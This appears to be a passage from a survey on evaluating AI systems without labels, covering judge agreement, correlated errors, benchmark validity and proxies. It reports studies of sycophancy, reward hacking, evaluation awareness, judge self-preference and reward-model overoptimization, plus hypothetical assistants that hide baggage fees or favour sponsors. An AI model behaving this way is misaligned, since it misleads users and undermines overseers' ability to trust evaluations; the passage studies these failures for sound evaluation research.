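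Three judges are just enough to estimate error rates when there are two possible answers. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: each judge's error rate on good bookings and on bad ones, and the share of bookings that are good. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two judges can suffice if they grade two populations with different shares of good cases. Each population supplies three numbers, and the six unknowns are two error rates for each judge and the share of good cases in each population. This works only if each judge has the same error rates in both populations. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the approach to software classifiers.

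### The three-judge formula

Emmanouil Platanios, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell brought agreement rates to machine learning in 2014. If judge $i$ is wrong with probability $e_i$, and judges $i$ and $j$ are both wrong on the same case with probability $e_{ij}$, then on a question with two answers they agree at the rate

$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}.$$

This equation always holds, because two judges agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. But three judges give three such equations with six unknowns. Independence makes $e_{ij}$ equal to $e_i e_j$, which removes three of the unknowns.

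The solution is simple if each judge is equally accurate on good and bad bookings. Let $p_i = 1 - e_i$ be the accuracy of judge $i$ and let $c_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a judge who is always wrong. Rescale the agreement rate in the same way, as $x_{ij} = 2a_{ij} - 1$. Then

$$x_{12} = 2\big[p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\big] - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1) = c_1c_2.$$

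The same holds for the other pairs, so

$$\frac{x_{12}\,x_{13}}{x_{23}} = \frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3} = c_1^2.$$

Suppose judges 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent. An evaluator who sees only these rates calculates $x_{12} = 0.48$, $x_{13} = 0.32$ and $x_{23} = 0.24$. This gives $c_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $c_1$ is 0.8 and the accuracy of judge 1 is 0.9. The corresponding formulas for the other two judges recover their accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

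However, $c_1$ could also be −0.8, because three judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with one another at exactly the same rates. As with the thrifty traveller and the incompetent spendthrift, the evaluator needs an assumption to remove the ambiguity, in this case that the judges are right more often than wrong. This is usually safe, but not on questions designed to mislead the judges.

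The formula also needs a lot of data, especially when some judges are weak. With 100 bookings, the standard error of $x_{23}$ is about 0.1. If $x_{23}$ were 0.34 by chance and the other two values were exact, the estimated accuracy of judge 1 would fall from 90 to 84 percent, and if $x_{23}$ were 0.14, the estimate would exceed 100 percent.

Real judges may be better at spotting bad bookings than at recognising good ones. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) handles this more general case using the covariances of the votes, which have the same product structure as $x_{12} = c_1c_2$, and a similar quantity for three judges at a time. A similar method in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical constraints, such as that two categories cannot both apply to one item, and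 estimated accuracies to within a few percent on four real datasets. The researchers had labels for those datasets, so they could check the estimates.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Now suppose that judges 1 and 2 are the same model under two names, with an accuracy of 0.8, and that judge 3 is independent of them with an accuracy of 0.7. Judges 1 and 2 always agree, so $x_{12} = 1$, while $x_{13}$ and $x_{23}$ are both 0.24. The formula gives

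$$c_1^2 = \frac{1 \times 0.24}{0.24} = 1,$$

which is an accuracy of 100 percent for both copies. The estimate for judge 3, the only one with an independent opinion, falls from 70 to 62 percent.

Partial overlap in the judges' mistakes causes a smaller error in the same direction. If judges 1 and 2 were different models and made independent mistakes, they would both be wrong on 4 percent of cases. If they are both wrong on 10 percent instead, they agree 80 percent of the time, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 89 percent when it is actually 80. Choosing the solution with the least dependence between judges does not correct the error for the copies, because accuracies of 100, 100 and 62 percent fit the agreement rates perfectly with no dependence.

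Adding judges can expose some kinds of overlap. Four judges produce 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, so an evaluator can test whether the model fits. But this test may miss a mistake that all the judges share. Suppose that every judge passes bookings with long explanations and fails those with short ones, apart from random slips. A model with two hidden classes will fit their votes very well, but its classes will be "long" and "short", and the reported accuracies will measure how well each judge detects length. No amount of agreement data can reveal this failure of construct validity.

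Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM and 349 on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both answer a mis-keyed question correctly are counted as sharing an error.

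A common precaution is to use judges from different developers. In the data of Kim and colleagues, models from the same company did have more errors in common, but the difference on HELM was only about two percentage points after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models also overlapped more, even across companies and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a fair comparison has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. The standard correction is

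$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models with 90 percent accuracy would match on 82 percent of questions by chance ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$), so if they match on 91 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to each option. By their measure, more capable models made more similar errors. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures do not describe current systems, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer judges to be more independent.

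Shared errors also distort judges' scores. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, from the same model family, as correct 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67 percent, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent against 41. These results are only correlational, because the experiment did not change a model's similarity to the judge while holding everything else fixed.

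A test by Kim and colleagues shows the mechanism more clearly because it used the judge's own answer as the key. The judge then marks an answer correct if it repeats the judge's mistake, and marks a correct answer wrong if the judge missed that question. Judges in this test overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use older, trusted models to grade newer ones.

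### An alarm without the independence assumption

Judges' votes can show that at least one judge is substandard without providing an estimate of any judge's accuracy. If two judges disagree about whether a booking is good or bad, at least one is wrong, however their errors are related. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this fact to build an alarm. The user sets a standard, such as "every judge is right more than half of the time on every type of answer". A program then checks, for each possible answer key, whether the judges could all meet the standard given their votes. If no key allows this, at least one judge is below standard.

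The example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges read two chatbots' answers and decide whether A is better, B is better or they are tied. The graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators. (The two papers by Corrada-Emmanuel disagree about which grader cast which votes, and the table follows the later one. The logic is the same either way.)

| | Panel: A | Panel: B | Panel: tie | Total |
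|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4: B | 2 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4: tie | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these votes trigger the alarm at a standard of 50 percent, and the later paper lowers the figure to 46. The table contradicts both claims. If GPT-4's votes are all correct, GPT-4 scores 100 percent on every label, and the panel is right on three of the four As (75 percent), ten of the 18 Bs (56 percent) and all three ties (100 percent). Both graders then meet either standard, so a correct alarm must not go off.

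The votes do rule out a stricter standard, that both graders are right more than two-thirds of the time on every label. GPT-4 voted for A only four times, so if the answer key had six or more As, GPT-4 would be right on at most two-thirds of them. By the same reasoning, the panel's ten votes for B limit the key to 14 Bs, and GPT-4's three ties limit it to four ties. A key that meets the standard can therefore have at most 5 + 14 + 4 = 23 answers, but there are 25 comparisons, so no such key exists. This proof assumes nothing about independence, the difficulty of the questions or the graders' motives.

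The result is also weak. Measured against a key built from human experts' votes on these comparisons, GPT-4 was right on only 14 percent of ties and the panel on only 25 percent of As. Both graders were therefore far below 50 percent on at least one label, but their votes alone do not prove that either was. If its program is correct, the alarm gives no false positives, but it can miss large failures and cannot identify the judge at fault.

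The alarm never goes off when judges cast identical votes, because those votes are one possible answer key, and every judge would score 100 percent on it. No standard can exclude that key, so the alarm can't distinguish two perfect judges from two copies of a bad judge. This is still an improvement on the three-judge formula, which would rate the copies as perfect.

Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same logic to human experts whose votes serve as an answer key. Experts on MT-Bench agree about 80 percent of the time. If two experts disagree on 20 percent of cases, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20 percent and they cannot both be more than 90 percent accurate. This assumes that each case has one correct answer, so an alarm may be caused by a flaw in the test rather than in the judges.

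### Training for agreement

Agreement is even weaker evidence when developers have trained for it. Consistency training teaches a model to respond alike to related prompts or across repeated attempts, using the model's own outputs in place of human labels. This differs from checking a system's existing answers against one another, which belongs with adversarial tests. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven methods on 108 model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault, and measured whether the fault became rarer.

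| Fault | Share of runs in which it became rarer |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples | 72% |
| Reward hacking: exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Reliance on spurious correlations in the training data | 50% |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with users who are wrong | 25% |

In the sycophancy test, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and ask whether that is right. A model that reliably says yes is perfectly consistent but wrong, because the answer is 6. Training a model's internal activations to match across different versions of a prompt reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but reduced sycophancy in only two of 20.

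Africa and Mani suggest that pressure towards uniformity preserved sycophancy and disrupted reward hacking because sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied a great deal. A control experiment supports part of this account. Training a model on its own unselected, unrevised outputs left sycophancy almost unchanged, whereas training it on drafts it had revised itself raised the rate by 7.8 percentage points. The effect also depended on the starting model. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in base Llama models but barely moved in versions already tuned to follow instructions. The faults were artificial and AI judges graded many of the tests, so the percentages may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. The results still show that a model can become more consistent and less aligned at the same time.

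### What a small labelled sample adds

All these problems get smaller if experts can label even a few cases. Twenty labels are enough to tell whether a judge is 90 or 10 percent accurate. In the example with two copies, where the formula gave judge 1 an accuracy of 100 percent, 20 labelled cases would have about a 99 percent chance of revealing at least one mistake. Labels also let the evaluator estimate $e_{ij}$, the rate at which two judges are wrong together, instead of assuming it.

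Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small labelled sample with a large number of machine judgements. Let $f(X)$ be the AI judge's mark for booking $X$, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and let $Y$ be the expert's mark. With $N$ bookings that only the judge has marked and $n$ that both have marked, the estimated share of good bookings is

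$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

The left-hand sum is the judge's average verdict on the large sample. The right-hand sum measures the judge's average error on the labelled sample and corrects for it. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of 10,000 bookings. Experts check 200 others, chosen at random from the same customers, and pass 160 of them, while the judge passes 180 of the same 200. The correction is (160 − 180)/200 = −0.10, so the estimate is 80 percent.

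The experts' marks alone would also have given 80 percent, so the judge only makes the estimate more precise. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 24 of the 200 bookings, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the experts' marks alone. Reaching 2.4 without the judge would take about 286 expert labels. If the judge's average error were the same but it disagreed with the experts on more than about 17 percent of bookings, the combined estimate would be less precise than the experts' marks alone. A later refinement of the method avoids this by giving an uninformative judge less weight.

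An inaccurate judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, and the errors of several judges need not be independent. However, the labelled cases must be a random sample of those the evaluator cares about, and the labels must be right. If neither the judge nor the experts notice a hidden baggage fee in a booking, the correction for that mistake is zero. Kim and colleagues found that a judge's error depends on which model it is grading, so an evaluator cannot measure the correction on one assistant and reuse it on another. They recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against labelled data. The same applies to graders used on deployment data, where the mix of cases also changes over time.

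### When both answers are right

The methods so far assume that each booking has one correct mark. When ten travel agents split evenly over whether a one-stop flight was "the best", a latent-class model has to attribute the split to error, and prediction-powered inference estimates the average of whatever the agents were asked to write down. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when raters find several answers reasonable but may give only one. It is the final version of their work on judges without gold labels.

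Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic, and 40 percent answer yes. It may be that 40 percent accept only yes and 60 percent accept only no. Or 10 percent may accept only yes, 30 percent only no, and 60 percent either answer, choosing between them at random. Both groups would produce the same split of votes, and adding raters would not tell them apart. But 70 percent of the second group consider "toxic" a reasonable description, compared with 40 percent of the first. That difference could matter a great deal to a website that wants to remove anything most people could reasonably find toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices identify the sets of answers raters find acceptable only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem right, such as choosing "maybe".

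This can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong AI judge. If a judge accepts the same answers as the human raters but breaks ties towards "toxic" where they break them towards "not toxic", it will look inaccurate, while a judge that happens to share their tie-breaking habit will look good. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, judges chosen by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by agreement on the full sets of acceptable answers.

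An earlier version of the paper shows how much a judge's measured agreement with humans can depend on what forced choices leave out. The raters had chosen "very toxic", "toxic", or "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody knows how many who chose the last option would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human filtering decisions 61 percent of the time and Mistral Small 6 percent. If 40 percent would have, Sonnet matched them 42 percent of the time and Mistral Small 100 percent. One would expect such a swing from a judge that finds "toxic" reasonable for almost every comment. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which judge is better.

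Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking both humans and AI judges for every answer they consider reasonable. Clear instructions also reduced the number of ratings needed in their simulations, where one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful as three on an underspecified one. The travel agents would each list every flight that could count as the best. The people who use the score would still have to decide whether a booking should pass when only half of the agents list it, and that depends on what the score is for.

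## Correlational studies: proxies and agreement between measures

Graders who read the same booking may all miss the same hidden fee, so evaluators also compare measures that work in different ways. If a score reflects how well an assistant serves travellers, it should fall as complaints rise and correlate only weakly with how polite the assistant sounds. Psychologists developed this approach for attributes such as anxiety and honesty, which also lack ground-truth labels.

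### Networks of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test that is supposed to measure how prone students are to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That fits anxiety, but a test of academic ambition might give the same result. The researcher therefore looks for evidence that would fit one interpretation but not the other. The scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and are highest among patients with anxiety. They hardly correlate with career aims, although they should if the test measures ambition. Together, these results make anxiety the better interpretation, though no single result establishes it.

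Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect an attribute to other attributes and to observable facts. We have grounds to say that a test measures the attribute it is named for when the network's predictions about its scores come true. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the measure it was compared with, or the theory, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

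A network can also produce a measure that is better than the standard it started from. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then gave more regular results than touch, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why. People now trust a thermometer even when a room feels warmer than the reading. Researchers might likewise first accept an alignment measure because it matches human judgements and later use it to correct those judgements, but only if someone finds comparably reliable laws about alignment.

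Correlations can also put rough limits on validity. Suppose that a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher defines as irrelevant to creativity. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 percent of the variation in test scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a puzzle that demands creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share due to creativity is 36 percent. Creativity then accounts for between 36 and 84 percent of the variation. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed the advice to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

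Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a checklist. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same attribute agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different attributes do not agree too much. Checking both takes at least two attributes and two methods, because every score mixes the attribute with the method used to measure it. One of their examples uses data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty, which researchers had measured through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The table compares part of those data with invented figures that would pass the checks.

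| Correlation between | Invented figures | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (ratings) and courtesy (test) | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Honesty (ratings) and honesty (test) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Courtesy (ratings) and honesty (test) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Honesty (ratings) and courtesy (test) | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Courtesy and honesty, both from ratings | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Courtesy and honesty, both from the test | 0.30 | 0.27 |

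In the invented column, the two measures of courtesy agree well, and so do the two measures of honesty. Both correlations are higher than any correlation between courtesy and honesty, even when the same method measured both. The real data show neither pattern. The two measures of courtesy barely correlate, and the test of courtesy correlates slightly better with rated honesty than with rated courtesy. By far the largest correlation, 0.74, is between courtesy and honesty as rated by the same classmates. It is nearly as high as the reliability of the ratings (0.82 and 0.80), so the classmates were apparently rating something like general popularity. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

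### Two questionnaires about trust

Most studies of trust in AI use questionnaires, most of which come from research on other kinds of machine. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them. The 12-item Trust between People and Automation scale, published in 2000, is the most popular. Researchers typically replace "the system" with "the AI" in its items without checking whether the scale still works. The Trust Scale for the AI Context, from 2023, has eight items adapted from older questionnaires.

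In the experiment, 1,485 American adults each watched two of four short videos, one showing a good system and one showing a bad one. The good systems were a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly and a self-driving car that drove safely through a city. The bad systems were a chatbot that claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and a self-driving car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in both questionnaires and several others.

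Both scales separated the good systems from the bad. On the newer scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the accurate chatbot averaged 3.55 and the inaccurate one 1.73. As predicted, scores on the newer scale correlated at 0.93 with the trust items of the older one and at 0.88 with a questionnaire about trust in the particular situation, but at only 0.37 with positive mood.

The scales differed when Scharowski and colleagues tested whether a single attribute could explain people's answers to all the items. One index of fit, which should be at least 0.95, was between 0.96 and 0.99 for the newer scale in all four videos, but reached only 0.89 for the older scale. A model of the older scale with separate attributes for trust and distrust reached 0.95 but failed another index. Even after the researchers dropped two items, it fitted well for only one of the four videos. They recommend the newer scale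 for measuring trust, and advise against combining the older scale's trust and distrust items into one score. However, distrust may not be a separate attribute. All the distrust items are worded negatively, and people sometimes misread such items or answer them carelessly, which could produce the same pattern.

These results support a claim about the attitudes of people who had nothing at stake. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust requires accepting vulnerability, so the scales may have measured how trustworthy the systems looked rather than trust itself. All the correlations come from questionnaires that the same person filled in within minutes, the same arrangement that misled people about the schoolchildren. The correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the newer scale borrowed from the older one. The systems also differed so much that almost any sensible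 questionnaire would have told them apart. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores would predict who relies on a system that is wrong one time in ten.

### Comparing trust with trustworthiness as people work

Trust is appropriate when it matches the system's trustworthiness, so a questionnaire supplies only half of the comparison. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built software that estimates both halves during use. Fifteen participants worked with a chatbot on tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps. At each step the software calculated

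$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t,$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust and $M_t$ an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. It diagnosed over-trust if the gap was above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, and under-trust if the gap was as far below zero.

The human estimate combined whether the participant accepted each answer with how they rated it. The machine estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general academic knowledge. Initial trust, taken from a questionnaire, ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The software therefore classified all 15 participants as under-trusting before any of them had used the chatbot.

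After that, the machine estimate changed only when an observer recorded an event, such as a flaw that the experimenters had planted, and judged its severity. This makes it hard to interpret the striking result that the gap narrowed in all six cases where participants supposedly trusted the chatbot too much and it then corrected an answer. The software counts every correction as evidence of trustworthiness, so $M_t$ rose automatically, whatever the participant thought. The two estimates also weren't independent, because participants could see both on the screen while they gave their ratings. Some of the questionnaire was scored in the wrong direction, so people who worried more about privacy started with a higher trust score.

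Ding and colleagues accept that nobody has validated the comparison between the two scales, so subtracting one from the other may be like subtracting a Celsius reading from a Fahrenheit one. The result about people's attention depends least on this subtraction. Participants' trust did not change at all after 16 of the 25 events that lowered the machine estimate. For future work, Ding and colleagues suggest tasks in which people choose between options whose quality is known independently, so that picking the worse option is an identifiable mistake. This would restore the ground-truth label but limit the method to tasks that have one.

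### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Applying the same checks to alignment requires a network of predictions about alignment, and researchers do not agree on one. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmark articles, found that alignment benchmarks often target attributes with disputed definitions, such as "harmlessness". Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. About 53 percent of the reviewed articles offered some evidence of construct validity, by a generous standard that counted arguments that the tasks were realistic. Only 35 percent compared the benchmark with others on similar attributes, the minimum for checking convergence.

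In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks lacked discriminant validity. They combined each model's capability benchmark results into a single score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. Models' rankings on those safety benchmarks closely followed this capability score. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

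Capability can also create false convergence. Suppose two safety benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability and nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which looks like respectable evidence that they measure the same kind of safety. The partial correlation removes the influence of capability $c$:

$$r_{12\cdot c} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1c}\,r_{2c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1c}^2)(1-r_{2c}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64}{0.36} = 0.$$

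If the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.75 with each other, the partial correlation would be about 0.31.

A safety benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. An assistant needs some ability to notice that a fare rule will hurt the traveller, so a more capable assistant may be safer in that respect. But the benchmark then adds little to the capability score, and it won't distinguish a capable assistant that serves the traveller from one that serves the sponsor.

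Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They later excluded eight benchmarks whose scores were unusable or hardly differed between models. They grouped the benchmarks by what the designers said they measured. Capability benchmarks converged but did not discriminate, because rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often failed to converge. Within the groups for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near zero or below. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with others in their own group.

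Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, can also reflect reasoning ability. A typical item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were on average 0.15 stronger than its correlations with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

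As with the classmates' ratings, Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks tended to rank models alike when they shared a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match with a short answer, or an AI judge). Sharing a format mattered about twice as much as sharing an attribute. When the researchers divided benchmarks only into those with an AI judge and those without, sharing an attribute no longer predicted a higher correlation. These benchmarks apparently measure, in part, how well a model's answers suit an AI judge.

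Scores for one pair of attributes, refusal and over-refusal, were related as the benchmark designers had predicted. Researchers created benchmarks of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, because a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score for refusing harmful ones. Models with good refusal scores tended to have bad over-refusal scores, and the over-refusal benchmark that Desai and colleagues examined more closely fitted its own group much better than any capability group. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this kind of specific, risky prediction.

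The cause of weak convergence elsewhere is still unclear. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is bad, because both are, or because there is no single attribute called bias. Desai and colleagues don't take low correlations as proof of poor design. All the tests were single exchanges in which the model only had to answer, so we can infer little from the results about agents that carry out tasks over many steps, such as booking flights.

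### Awareness inside a model and in its words

Evaluation awareness can make test results misleading, and measures of it are subject to the same uncertainty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured it in two ways in six open-weight models.

One measure is a probe of the model's internal activations. To build it, Heidari and colleagues reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues recorded the model's activations for each prompt and averaged the differences within pairs to get a direction in activation space. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random real conversation above a random test question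 more than 70 percent of the time. The other measure is based on the model's written output. An AI judge rated, from 0 to 3, how clearly the output showed awareness of a test. For every model, at least 93.9 percent of outputs scored 0.

The two measures barely agreed on individual prompts. The largest correlation across all layers and models was below 0.19, and the probe did no better than a random direction in four of the six models.

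Part of this is arithmetic. When only a small share $p$ of outputs gets a mark above 0, even perfect agreement can't produce a high rank correlation. If each output counts as one data point and almost all the marks above 0 are equal, the ceiling is about

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

The ceiling is 0.41 for the model with the most marks above 0 (6.1 percent) and 0.07 for the model with the fewest (0.17 percent). Every prompt in this comparison also came from one honesty benchmark, so the model was always being tested and the probe had less variation to detect. However, the ceiling doesn't explain why the probe did no better than a random direction, since a good probe should have come closer to the ceiling.

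The probe may also be detecting something other than awareness, because real conversations and benchmark questions differ in style as well as purpose. Alternatively, a model may represent the difference without mentioning it. An experiment on four of the models supports some connection between the probe's direction and what the models say. Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side during generation raised the judge's marks, with the largest increase for each model ranging from 0.2 to 1.5 points. The direction can therefore influence what a model says about tests, although its natural level does not predict which answers will mention them. Evaluators who see no mention of testing in a transcript can't conclude that the model had no internal sign of it.

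### Falling sentiment as a sign of misbehaviour

Correlations have a more practical use when one measure is easy to collect. An evaluator can label a small sample, measure how well some observable quantity predicts the labels, and then use that quantity as a proxy where there are no labels. A travel company might find that customers who write back within an hour usually have a faulty booking, and then check only those bookings. Since the evaluator has no labels for the other cases, they have to assume that the same relationship holds in them.

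*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used falling user sentiment as a proxy for misaligned behaviour. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset, then considered whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations with falling sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, and only the user's dismay showed that the assistant had guessed wrong, so the proxy provided something close to a label of the user's intent.

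Violations are twice as common in conversations where sentiment falls, which makes falling sentiment useful for finding examples but weak as a measure. Sheahan gives the ratio but not the rates, so suppose that sentiment falls in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and that violations occur in 2 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The 100 conversations then contain two violations and the other 900 contain nine. Someone who reviewed only the 100 would read 98 conversations without violations and miss more than four-fifths of all violations. The missed violations could include cases where the assistant flattered users or quietly sold them a sponsored flight, since those users may leave happy.

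The labels behind the ratio apparently came from AI judges too. If so, the two measures share a method. A judge that has read a user's angry message may search more thoroughly for faults or blame the assistant more readily, which would raise the ratio even if violations were equally common whether or not users were angry. Human experts provided labels for a separate test, built from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. More capable judges came closer to the experts' severity ratings and detected more of the problems. This is evidence that the judges can recognise misbehaviour, but it doesn't check the twofold ratio.

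Sheahan also compared successive models. From conversations alone, the judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched public reactions and the company's release notes. Cronbach and Meehl recommend this kind of check, in which a test has to separate groups that people already believe to be different. The result is better evidence that the judges can detect known differences than that they can detect the unknown ones OpenAI hoped to find.

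### What happens when a system optimises the proxy

OpenAI used sentiment to direct its search but did not train models to improve it. Optimising for a proxy can destroy the correlation that made it useful, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an assistant trained to keep travellers cheerful might stop mentioning baggage fees, which would improve sentiment while making violations more common.

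Suppose the proxy is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, and its correlation with quality is $\rho$. If both follow a bell curve, an answer that is $z$ standard deviations above average on the proxy is on average $\rho z$ standard deviations above average in quality. With $\rho = 0.8$, an answer 3 standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected quality 2.4 standard deviations above average. The proxy overstates the gain, but choosing a higher-scoring answer never lowers expected quality. It can do so only if the relationship between proxy and quality changes among unusual answers, which are the ones a strong optimiser finds.

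Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human grading on the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they used a grader model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies that imitated its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

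They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. The gain in gold score followed a simple formula in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Beyond that point, the proxy score can keep rising while the gold score falls.

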